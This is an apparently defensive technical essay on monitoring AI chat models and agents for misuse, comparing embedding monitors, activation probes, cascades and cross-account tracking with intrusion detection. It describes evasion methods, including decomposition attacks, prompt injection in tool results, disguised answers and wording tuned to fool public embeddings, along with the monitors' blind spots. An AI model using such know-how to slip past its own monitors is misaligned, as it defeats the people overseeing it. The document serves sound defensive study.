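An embedding-based monitor sees a message *x* only through its embedding *f*(*x*). If a harmful and a harmless message had the same embedding, the monitor would have to treat them alike. Messages that are merely close also cause difficulty. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, the scores of two messages *x* and *y*, before conversion to probabilities, differ by at most

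‖*w*‖ × ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖.

The developer can separate close neighbours by making the weights larger, but small, innocent changes in wording may then change the verdict too.

Harmful and harmless messages can have similar embeddings because developers train general-purpose embedding models to preserve topic and meaning, not harmfulness. For example, an arsonist and a fire investigator may ask the same question about how an accelerant affects burn patterns.

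A monitor can have a high AUC despite this overlap, because AUC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless messages. Suppose 95% of the harmless test messages are about unrelated subjects, and the monitor ranks every harmful message above all of them. If its AUC is only 0.65 on the other 5%, which share a topic with the harmful messages, its overall AUC is still 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.98.

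Evidence from activation probes suggests that such a gap is realistic. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.59 to 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts matched by topic, where guessing would score 0.5. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also found that a detector based on a model's internal processing was worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts when the harmless ones touched on sensitive subjects.

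*Sentra-Guard* (2025) makes the opposite claim, reporting an AUC of 1.00 and no overlap near the decision boundary. Yet its detector raised seven false alarms on prompts with technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", an instrument that measures the heat a substance gives off when it burns. A test with more prompts of this kind might well have produced a lower score. Detectors with a high AUC can also miss harmful messages. The classifier in *Reflex-Guard* had an AUC of 0.99 on its main test but missed DrAttack at its usual threshold.

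Developers can reduce the overlap with better training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists the legitimate uses closest to each kind of harm, along with the vocabulary they share, and trains a classifier on matched harmful and harmless prompts. For arson, the legitimate uses include forensic analysis and fire-science teaching. This training forces the classifier to use more than the shared words, but the classifier still cannot separate two requests that differ only in an unstated purpose.

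Another option is a model that reasons about the whole text. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill" for stopping a computer process. That was the best overall result among the models compared, but it still means about one false alarm in 21 such prompts.

Using the chat model's activations does not automatically add the missing information. Mishra and colleagues found that probes reading the activations at the end of a user's request did about as well as classifiers trained on ordinary sentence embeddings. Probes reading the activations just before the reply detected more harm, but the gain tracked whether the chat model would refuse. A monitor that relies on that signal is a poor independent check, because the same inputs are likely to mislead both models.

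### Features an attacker cannot give up

A monitor can guarantee detection if it looks for something that the harm requires. Suppose that every member of *H* has a property *p*. A detector that reliably recognises *p* and flags every case that has it will flag every member of *H*, whatever else the attacker changes. Its false positive rate will be the share of harmless cases that also have *p*. If that share were 2% at the invented chat service, the detector would raise about 200,000 false alarms a day.

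Designers should therefore look for features that an attacker cannot change without giving up the goal, and that harmless users seldom need. An attack meant to add an account to a computer has to write to the password file, which harmless users seldom need to do, but it can change the order of the surrounding system calls. In a conversation, users can change their wording, language, tone and claimed profession and still want the same thing. But a reply that teaches someone to make a poison has to contain the method however the user phrased the question, which is one reason to monitor replies and actions as well as requests.

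Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology block, which partly follows this rule because users can usually hide a harmful purpose more easily than they can hide that a question is about biology. But when a toxicologist and a poisoner need the same answer, a monitor can tell them apart only with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified profession.

### How many attackers will adapt?

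Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that mimicry matters less in practice than in theory, because exploiting the details of a learned detector takes considerable effort and skill, and most attackers don't bother. Inoue and Somayaji had reached a similar view. They thought only one of the attacks in the first published test of system-call detection could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack. They believed people avoided anomaly detectors less because of mimicry than because the detectors needed training and were expected to raise false alarms. They also pointed out that firewalls and virus scanners are worth having even though determined attackers can get around them.

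But few people used those anomaly detectors, so attackers had little reason to adapt to them. Wagner and Soto expected this to change if a detector became popular, because the writers of shared attack scripts would add countermeasures. The script they studied already had a countermeasure against another defence, the common practice of confining a program to one part of the file system. It tried to escape this confinement by default, so anyone who ran the script used the countermeasure without having to understand it.

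Jailbreaks spread in much the same way. One person finds a way around a model's safety training, and many others copy it. Sommer and Paxson may therefore still be right that few attackers tailor their own attacks, but many can use an attack that somebody else has tailored. Against people who only copy, how quickly the provider updates its similarity store matters more than whether *N* and *H* overlap.

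AI weakens the argument about effort more directly, since a language model can reword a request in seconds. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of an attacker's variants and its misses are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 variants gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the provider suspends the account after three alarms, the chance falls to about 3%, because the attacker rarely gets a fourth try. Real misses are not independent, and a suspension achieves little if the attacker can easily open another account. Still, a provider that acts on failed attempts gets much more protection from the same detector than one that only blocks each message it flags.

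How much the remaining attackers matter depends on the harm they could do. A monitor that stops the many fraudsters who never adapt prevents most of the losses, even if a few skilled ones get through. But among people seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands, one who adapts successfully may do more damage than all the others combined. For harms like this, a provider should not rely on a detection rate measured on people who did not try to evade the monitor.

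## What should a monitor observe, and over what span?

A monitor can detect only harm that shows in what it observes, so its designer has to choose where to place it and how much traffic to judge at once. Ptacek and Newsham argued in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998) that a network sensor often sees too little to know what is happening on the machines it protects. For example, two packets may carry different versions of the same bytes. Some machines keep the first version to arrive and others keep the later one, so the sensor may read a harmless command while the server runs a harmful one. An intrusion detection system running on the server can see the effects, such as a changed password file.

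An embedding-based monitor with its own encoder has much the same problem as the network sensor. If the encoder processes only the first 512 tokens, the monitor will miss an instruction at the end of a long message, but the chat model will still follow it. The chat model's activations, replies and tool calls (the commands an agent uses to send email or run programs) are closer to the harm. Activations are produced as the chat model itself processes the message, any dangerous information it gives the user is in the reply, and a tool call is often the harmful act itself.

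Observing later leaves less time to prevent the harm. A monitor that checks replies must either delay them or let the user read text that a later alarm cannot take back, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues note in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026).

### Judging the agent's actions

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares 17 monitor configurations, mostly language models with different instructions, on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. Some transcripts contain a decomposition attack, in which the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Others contain a prompt injection hidden in the result of a tool call. The researchers measured when each monitor first raised an alarm.

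One paper defines a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to message 68.

| Message | What the agent does | First flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords | Too early |
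| 25 | Commits to sending the email | Credited |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | Credited |
| 67 | Commits to emailing the company's financial data to the attacker | Credited |
| 68 | Sends the data | Credited |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

The next table shows results for four configurations of the language model Gemma 4. The shares in the window are for a false positive rate of up to 10%.

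| What the monitor judges | Split-up harm: AUC | First flag in window | Prompt injection: AUC | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Agent's latest action, seen in context | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

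A monitor that judges the intent of the conversation fails on prompt injection because it reacts to the planted instruction even when the agent ignores it. Every transcript in that test contains such an instruction, and even at its strictest threshold the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. This result depends on counting an ignored injection as harmless. An operator looking for attackers would want to know about ignored injections, just as an IDS reports failed attacks. But blocking an agent that has already ignored the instruction only interrupts the user's work.

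When harm was split up, the monitors usually flagged it too early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email. Many operators would be glad to stop an agent at that point, so the low scores are partly due to where the window opens. The monitor of intent also often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

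The scores may also be too high, because the researchers picked the best threshold on the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share in the window fell from 50% to 38% for the monitor of quotations and from 43% to 21% for the monitor of actions in context. The window is also uncertain, because language models labelled where it opens, and two of them agreed on the exact message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

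A monitor can also mistake a refusal for suspicious behavior. When the agent declined to continue, the monitor of intent typically scored the refusal at 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because it treated the agent's stated concern as confirmation. The monitor of actions scored the same refusals close to 1.

These results come from transcripts that one model wrote, with no attacker trying to fool the monitors. A 10% false positive rate would also mean about a million false alarms a day at the hypothetical chat service. The comparison still supports judging actions in context.

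### Reading the model as it works

Alfano and colleagues built their probe at Reflection AI for the company's model, Beam. At every token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer, reduces them to 64 features and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers. It calculates its score from this memory, so earlier parts of the conversation affect the score.

For the test, a language model divided 6,282 conversations into passages and labelled them. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text with a written policy. Both used thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations.

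| | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The two monitors are almost equally good at finding conversations that contain harm. The probe is better at finding the harmful passage, which matters when the provider wants to interrupt the conversation. The 20-point gap overstates this advantage because the probe also flagged more harmless passages. Some of those, however, looked harmful when the researchers read them. The probe was also trained on labels produced by the same process as the test labels, while the text monitor was given only the policy. The probe still separated harmful from harmless passages better when the two were compared over the same range of false positive rates.

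In conversations containing harm, the probe raised its first alarm during the first harmful passage in 56% of cases, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%. When Alfano and colleagues trained similar probes with a single label for each conversation, the probes recognised harmful conversations slightly better but were much worse at finding the harmful passages. A provider that wants to interrupt at the right moment therefore needs training data with labelled passages.

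The probe does little arithmetic, but the system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors, running the probe on one of the four reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than without monitoring.

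Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker had got past Beam's safeguards in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, and the probe flagged 1,195 of those successes. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker had no access to the probe's alarms, so it could not adapt to them. The tests cover one model and one kind of harm, and a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data.

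### What an average hides

One way to look for harm spread over several messages is to average the embeddings of the whole conversation, but this can hide a single harmful message. If harmless messages have the mean embedding μ and one of *n* messages has the harmful embedding *h*, the expected average is

μ + (*h* − μ)/*n*.

In a conversation of 50 messages, a single harmful message moves the average only 2% of the way from μ to *h*. Suppose a linear classifier gives each harmless message a score of −4 and the harmful one +4, then converts scores to probabilities. The harmful message alone gets a probability of 98%. The averaged conversation scores −3.84, which converts to 2.1%, compared with 1.8% for a completely harmless conversation.

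Averaging works better when every message contains a little evidence, because random variation cancels out and the shared signal remains. But an average can never exceed the highest score. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives the example of a 20-message attack that scores no higher than one suspicious message. If every message scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the attack never triggers an alarm, however long it lasts.

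A sliding window avoids some of this dilution. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) takes a detector built for single messages and applies it to the last few user messages joined together, scoring them at every turn and keeping the highest score. A longer window provides more context but also includes more harmless text.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove in *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) that no fixed window of recent messages is long enough in general. An attacker can reveal something important early, fill the window with small talk and then make the final request. If a harmless user could send the same recent messages, the monitor cannot tell the attacker from that user, which is another case of the overlap problem.

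The monitor therefore has to carry information forward. La Malfa and colleagues show that a perfect summary may need exponentially many possible states. Such a summary may still take little storage, since a list of 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million possible states but occupies only 20 bits. Knowing in advance which 20 facts to record is harder than storing them.

### Adding up weak evidence

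A running score carries forward a single number. *SafeDream* (2026) uses the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method published by Page in 1954 for detecting a change in a series of measurements. After message *t*, the score is

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where κ is a baseline and Λₜ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is the log-odds of the estimated probability *p* that message *t* is harmful. The monitor raises an alarm when *G*ₜ reaches a threshold.

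Suppose harmless messages have average log-odds of −4, a probability of harm of about 2%, and the designer sets κ to −3 and the threshold to 6. If an attacker's messages each have a 10% probability of harm, their log-odds are −2.2 and each adds 0.8 to the score. The alarm sounds at the eighth message, although no single message looks likely to be harmful. Each harmless message subtracts 1 on average, so the score of a harmless conversation usually stays close to zero.

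*SafeDream* sets its baseline, κ, to the average log-odds of harmless messages. This could cause false alarms in long conversations, because harmless messages then don't lower the score on average. If their log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score after 100 harmless messages is above 7. A higher baseline prevents this but lets an attacker keep the score low by sending a harmless message after each suspicious one.

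Corll's formula starts with the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious text pattern, plus bonuses for variety, escalation and repetition. Four messages that each score 0.5 then total 0.95, whereas their average is 0.5. In a test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations. However, Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories that the patterns cover. The detector caught nothing in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent wording. Harmless messages also lower the share of matches, so the same four messages among 36 harmless ones total only 0.545, below the threshold of 0.7.

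### Following an account across conversations

A monitor that judges each conversation separately can't take earlier ones into account, but a user who starts a new conversation still has the answers from them. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested how much this helps an attacker. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb, into innocent-looking steps and tried them on nine models. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of the required parts. The success rate was 18.7% when all the steps were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. Splitting the work made little difference with some models.

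The detector keeps an inventory of the attack components that each account has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs, such as a login form that captures passwords. After every conversation, a language model reads the chat model's replies and marks which components the user has obtained. The detector flags the account when its inventory contains enough of the components for any one attack. Neither harmless conversations nor repeated requests change the inventory.

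Isak and Dressman compared the inventory with two alternatives on 336 cases. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, assuming half the cases were attacks.

| What the detector judges | Attacks caught, out of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 75 | 3 |
| The account's 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 |
| The account's inventory | 126 | 6 |

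Looking across conversations made a large difference, but the two ways of doing it performed about equally well. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise found that a store of a user's most suspicious requests handles harmless filler better than a window of the latest ones. But an attacker can crowd evidence out of such a store. When Isak and Dressman copied one attack conversation 25 times, the store's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while the inventory's fell from 73% to 66%.

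Like other signatures, the inventory can only detect attacks that experts have already broken down into components. Its entries are also never deleted, so harmless users can gradually fill it. Suppose an attack needs five components, and a harmless user has a 5% chance of obtaining each one in any month. If these chances are independent, about 0.006% of harmless users will have all five after three months, but 18% will after two years. The chances may not be independent, because a web developer, for example, may need a login form, an email template and hosting instructions in the same week. Deleting old entries reduces these false alarms, but a patient attacker can wait for the deletion.

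### When the attacker uses several accounts

An attacker can also give each step to a different account. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one component. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. If the provider sees the same requests, times and account details in both cases, any rule it uses will treat the two cases alike. Sun and colleagues prove this and point out that a better classifier cannot help, because the provider does not know who receives the answers.

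A provider can restrict new accounts without blocking many harmless users if those users usually request these components from established accounts. But this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what the provider blocks. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who learned this way succeeded in 99.4% of cases, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan.

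Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. The defences were allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. They conclude that the provider needs evidence or controls beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks or a charge for opening accounts. Identity checks make it harder to use many accounts, but they exclude people who cannot pass them and attach real names to private conversations.

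### What a longer memory costs users

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and monitoring over a longer span means more surveillance. How much a provider has to keep depends on the method. It keeps one number for a running score and a short list for an inventory. If it stores suspicious messages, it keeps some of the text most likely to embarrass or incriminate the user. Replacing the text with embeddings does not make it anonymous, because embeddings preserve what the text is about.

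Even a short list can be sensitive if it records that somebody obtained instructions for making a chemical. The provider has a reason to keep the text of conversations as well as the list. When experts add a new attack to the inventory, the provider needs that text to check past conversations for the attack's components.

The provider can set different retention periods for different harms. A few weeks may be enough to catch someone assembling a phishing kit, and a short period limits the false alarms that build up in an inventory. Weapons that could kill many people may justify a longer record, but the provider can limit it to the few components that matter and keep it closed to reviewers until an alarm occurs.

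## How should cheap and expensive detectors be combined?

A provider can run several detectors, in more than one place, and combine their results. Axelsson traces this idea in intrusion detection to two 1988 papers, one by Halme and Kahn and one by Lunt, which suggested combining signature and anomaly detection so that each would cover the other's weakness. Axelsson also asked whether a combination always protects at least as well as its parts. It does not, because the protection depends on the rule used to combine the results.

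### Requiring two kinds of evidence

A bot is a malicious program that infects a computer and takes orders from a remote server. Sensors at the edge of a network raise a constant stream of alarms about scans and attempted break-ins, most of which come to nothing. Gu, Porras and colleagues, in *BotHunter*, therefore used such alarms only as raw evidence. Their system sorts the warnings about each machine into five events:

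1. An outside computer scans the machine.
2. An outside computer sends it an exploit.
3. The machine downloads a program.
4. The machine contacts a command server.
5. The machine starts scanning outside computers.

The warnings come from Snort, which has 1,383 rules, and from two anomaly detectors, one for scans and one for unusual bytes in incoming traffic. BotHunter reports an infection only if, within a limited time, a machine shows either an incoming exploit and at least one of the outgoing events (3 to 5), or two different outgoing events. It applies this rule by adding up weights: 0.34 for each outgoing event, 0.28 for an exploit that Snort recognises, and 0.09 each for a scan or unusual bytes. When the designers calibrated the weights, nearly all infection patterns scored above 0.65. All the incoming warnings add up to only 0.47, so BotHunter never reports a machine just because it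 was attacked.

On a network of decoy machines, BotHunter found 1,920 of 2,019 infections (95.1%), and corrupted recordings caused most of the misses. These infections were much alike, since all entered through the same two network ports. On a university network, the sensors produced 2.56 million warnings in four months, which BotHunter reduced to 98 reports. Ordinary use of a mail and file server explained 60 of these, and Gu and colleagues assumed that the rest were false too. Precision may therefore have been close to zero, but a person can easily check one report a day.

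### Trying the request on a copy

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to be attacked. It can run monitoring tools that are too slow for a real server, but it collects no data on an attacker who goes straight for the real one. Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues solved this in *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (2005) by sending suspicious visitors to a copy of the real server with these tools installed.

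A filter first drops known attacks. Anomaly detectors then examine the remaining requests and divert suspicious ones to a copy of the server, or "shadow", which shares the real server's data. The shadow surrounds each block of working memory with protected memory, so an attack that writes past the end of a block causes a fault. When that happens, the shadow undoes the attack's changes and updates the filter to drop similar requests. If no fault occurs, the visitor gets the normal reply a little late.

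The instruments added 20% to 50% to the work of handling a request, but only for requests diverted to the shadow web server. That server could handle about 1,300 requests a second, while the anomaly detectors raised fewer than one false alarm a minute even at high sensitivity. The designers could therefore make the detectors very sensitive without blocking harmless visitors. The prototype's shadow recognised only attacks on memory, so any other kind of attack that reached it would have succeeded.

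This second stage adds new evidence because the shadow shows what a request does, whereas the anomaly detector's judgment is based on what the request looks like. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring applies the same idea to conversations by trying a suspected jailbreak on another model.

### What a second stage gains and loses

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and a costlier one checks what it flags. If the final alarm needs both, the detection rate and false positive rate of the whole are

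*D* = *D*₁ × *D*₂ and *F* = *F*₁ × *F*₂,

where *D*₂ and *F*₂ are the second stage's rates on the cases the first stage has flagged. The table starts from the invented chat service's 950 correct and 9,999 false alarms a day.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Second stage keeps 95% of correct and 1% of false alarms | about 902 | 100 | 90% |
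| Second stage keeps 95% of correct and 20% of false alarms | about 902 | 2,000 | 31% |

In the last row, the stages make some of the same mistakes. A second stage that flags 1% of all harmless conversations may flag 20% of the harmless ones that the first stage flagged, because those include the thriller drafts and the toxicology homework.

Every stage also misses some harmful cases. The second stage here dismisses about 48 harmful cases a day, which lowers overall detection from 95% to 90%, and a third stage like it would lower detection to 86%. Later stages also can't recover harmful cases that the first stage cleared. An attacker has to evade only one stage, and the cheap one may be the easier target.

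An "either one flags" rule catches more harmful conversations but raises more false alarms. If their errors were independent, two monitors that each detect 95% of harmful conversations and flag 0.1% of harmless ones would together catch 99.75%. But they would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day, and precision would fall to 4.8%. Similarly, adding anomaly detectors to the guard model in the MOOD benchmark caught more jailbreaks but flagged almost all harmless Swahili.

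The attraction of a cascade is its cost. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per conversation, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *q* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂.

Since the first stage's alarms only trigger another check, the provider can set its threshold low enough to flag far more traffic than it could acceptably block.

### From two classifiers to a cascade at Anthropic

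In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an "either one flags" rule to keep Anthropic's Claude from helping with weapons. One classifier read the user's prompt, another read the reply as Claude wrote it, and either could block the exchange. Both were language models trained on synthetic examples, which another model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

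Anthropic tested the system by paying people to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. On a sample of their prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

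A later version used smaller models and many more descriptions of harmless content. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant, but the sample had only 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounted to 19 refusals. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system of this kind, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. In the last two days, four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

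Attackers could also get past both classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how they scattered a harmful question among the functions of a computer program, and the input classifier overlooked it. They then told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", which misled the classifier that saw only the reply. Anthropic's researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and in the final system they replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe.

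| System | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

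Here, a serious vulnerability means an attack that drew out at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of eight questions.

The last saving follows from the cost formula. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for most of that. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total down to about 0.055, an eighth as much. Cascading contributed less to the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8, because a newer, more efficient large classifier had cut compute threefold by itself.

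The final system refused fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe passed on. Had the probe blocked everything it flagged, it would have refused 110 times as many. Nor does the large classifier decide alone. The system averages the two detectors' log-odds of harm:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

If the probe's log-odds are 3 and the classifier's are −1, the combined score is 1.2, so a strongly positive score from the probe can outweigh a weakly negative one from the classifier.

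The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, so the 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. The questions and rewards also changed between campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

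### Two thresholds at Google

Kramár and colleagues gave their probe for cyberattacks two thresholds. The probe alone decides the easy cases, passing requests that score below the lower threshold and raising an alarm for those above the upper one. Requests in between go to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with written instructions.

One evaluation used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

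The separate results suggest why the pair might work well together.

| Test | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

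The probe and Flash miss the same number of short attacks, but the probe is better at catching known jailbreaks and Flash is better at catching disguised or gradual attacks. The cascade benefits from this difference only when the probe is uncertain. If the probe confidently passes an attack written as a story, the attack never reaches Flash.

A poor first stage can ruin a cascade. A simple probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the attacks' scores. The probe in the table uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text instead and missed 3%.

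The detector that uses less compute can be the stronger one. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe located harmful passages better than a language model reading the text. Even then, a second detector is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Where an embedding-based monitor fits

An embedding-based monitor can work as a first stage even if it would be useless on its own. If the provider can check 5% of its traffic more closely, the monitor can flag 5% of harmless conversations, 500 times the 0.01% at which the chat service's precision reached about half. But at that threshold it has to catch nearly every attack of each kind that matters, including attacks from sources kept out of its training data. Ganguly and colleagues' T3 missed more than half of HarmBench at about this false positive rate, so it would not work as a general screen.

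A first screen that uses little compute is most promising when the harm belongs to a narrow subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of a system whose first tier determines only whether content is related to biology, leaving the harder judgement to a model that uses more compute. Embeddings suit the first tier's question because they preserve topic. They are much less useful as a first screen for fraud, which may concern many topics, such as rent, romance or a missing parcel.

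An attacker can hide even the subject of a conversation. In one example from Anthropic's researchers, a user asks for a way to make hydrochloric acid through a riddle about "winter's breath", and the chat model answers in the same terms. If the monitor uses a public embedding model, an attacker can also search on his own computer for wording whose embedding is close to those of harmless texts. He cannot do this with a probe unless he has the chat model's activations. For the most serious harms, a provider should therefore run a probe or another detector on all traffic alongside the embedding-based monitor, and let either one trigger the second stage.

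An embedding-based monitor can reasonably flag conversations for a closer look. It should never suspend an account or report a user on its own, since its score contains almost no information about the user's purpose. It should also never be the only check before a model gives out instructions for a weapon.

### Do two detectors fail on the same cases?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares how different detectors rank the same jailbreak attempts. Two text classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than the probe and a text classifier did, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. This is encouraging because the probe was trained on another text classifier's labels and might have learned to repeat its mistakes.

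Counting the errors that two detectors share is more direct than computing a rank correlation, which covers all scores, because a cascade depends on errors at particular thresholds. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful test conversations. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 10 of the same conversations. If they both miss 60, flagging a conversation when either detector flags it gives a miss rate of 6% instead of 1%. The developer should count shared errors separately for harmful and harmless conversations, since two accurate detectors agree on most of a mixed test set because both are right.

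To find out how many false alarms will survive a cascade, the developer has to run the second stage on the first stage's false alarms. If the second stage dismisses all of 300 such cases, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the first stage's false alarms will survive. A test on 300 random harmless conversations would reveal little, because the first stage would flag almost none of them.

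Shared misses are harder to measure on live traffic. At the chat service, the first stage passes 50 harmful conversations a day among nearly 10 million, so a random sample of 200,000 would contain about one. The developer has to use known attacks instead, including some by red-teamers who know about both stages and try to evade both with the same attack. Older attacks, written to fool one detector or none, may make the two detectors look more independent than they are.

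## Which operating practices have lasted?

Whatever detectors a provider combines, people still have to decide what to look for, keep the detectors up to date and respond to alarms. Operators of intrusion detectors have done this work for decades, and some of their practices have lasted through several generations of software. Researchers have measured benefits from two, writing narrow rules and updating them quickly. The evidence for the others is mostly the judgement of people who ran the systems.

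### Write down who the attacker is

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, designers can't tell whether a missed attack is a fault or something they chose not to cover. In Paxson's threat model for the network monitor Bro, the main threat was outsiders connecting over the internet. He assumed that they would eventually know Bro's techniques and source code, and would attack the monitor itself. He also assumed that an attacker would control at most one end of a connection, so that Bro could trust the other. If an attacker controlled both ends, the two machines could exchange hidden messages that are extremely hard to detect, and Paxson chose not to cover that case.

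A chat model that follows its training is like a trustworthy machine, but after a jailbreak it may help the attacker hide the harm. Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, got a model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. A provider should therefore state in its threat model whether the monitor has to work when the chat model is cooperating with the attacker.

A provider could start from Zhang and colleagues' list of 14 categories of threat to applications built on language models, which includes the ways an attack can enter for each. Most of the categories concern attacks on the application or its data. Only one covers misuse, and it also includes tools with too many privileges and automatic publishing without review. A provider worried about harmful requests would have to divide that category by type of harm and type of user.

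### Kruegel's detector for malformed web requests

Sommer and Paxson praised a detector by Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna as an example of narrow scope. Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, examined only requests that pass values to a program on a web server, such as "user=johndoe" for a login program. Their detector learns a separate profile for each program from the first 1,000 requests to it. It then applies six tests to each new request:

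- the length of each value;
- its mix of characters;
- its structure;
- whether it belongs to a small set of permitted values;
- which parameters appear together;
- the order of the parameters.

Several of these tests look for something that an attack is likely to need. To overflow a program's memory, for example, an attacker may have to send several hundred bytes in a field that normally holds a short name. If the lengths seen in training have mean μ and variance σ², the detector gives a value of length *l* the probability

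*p*(*l*) = σ²/(*l* − μ)².

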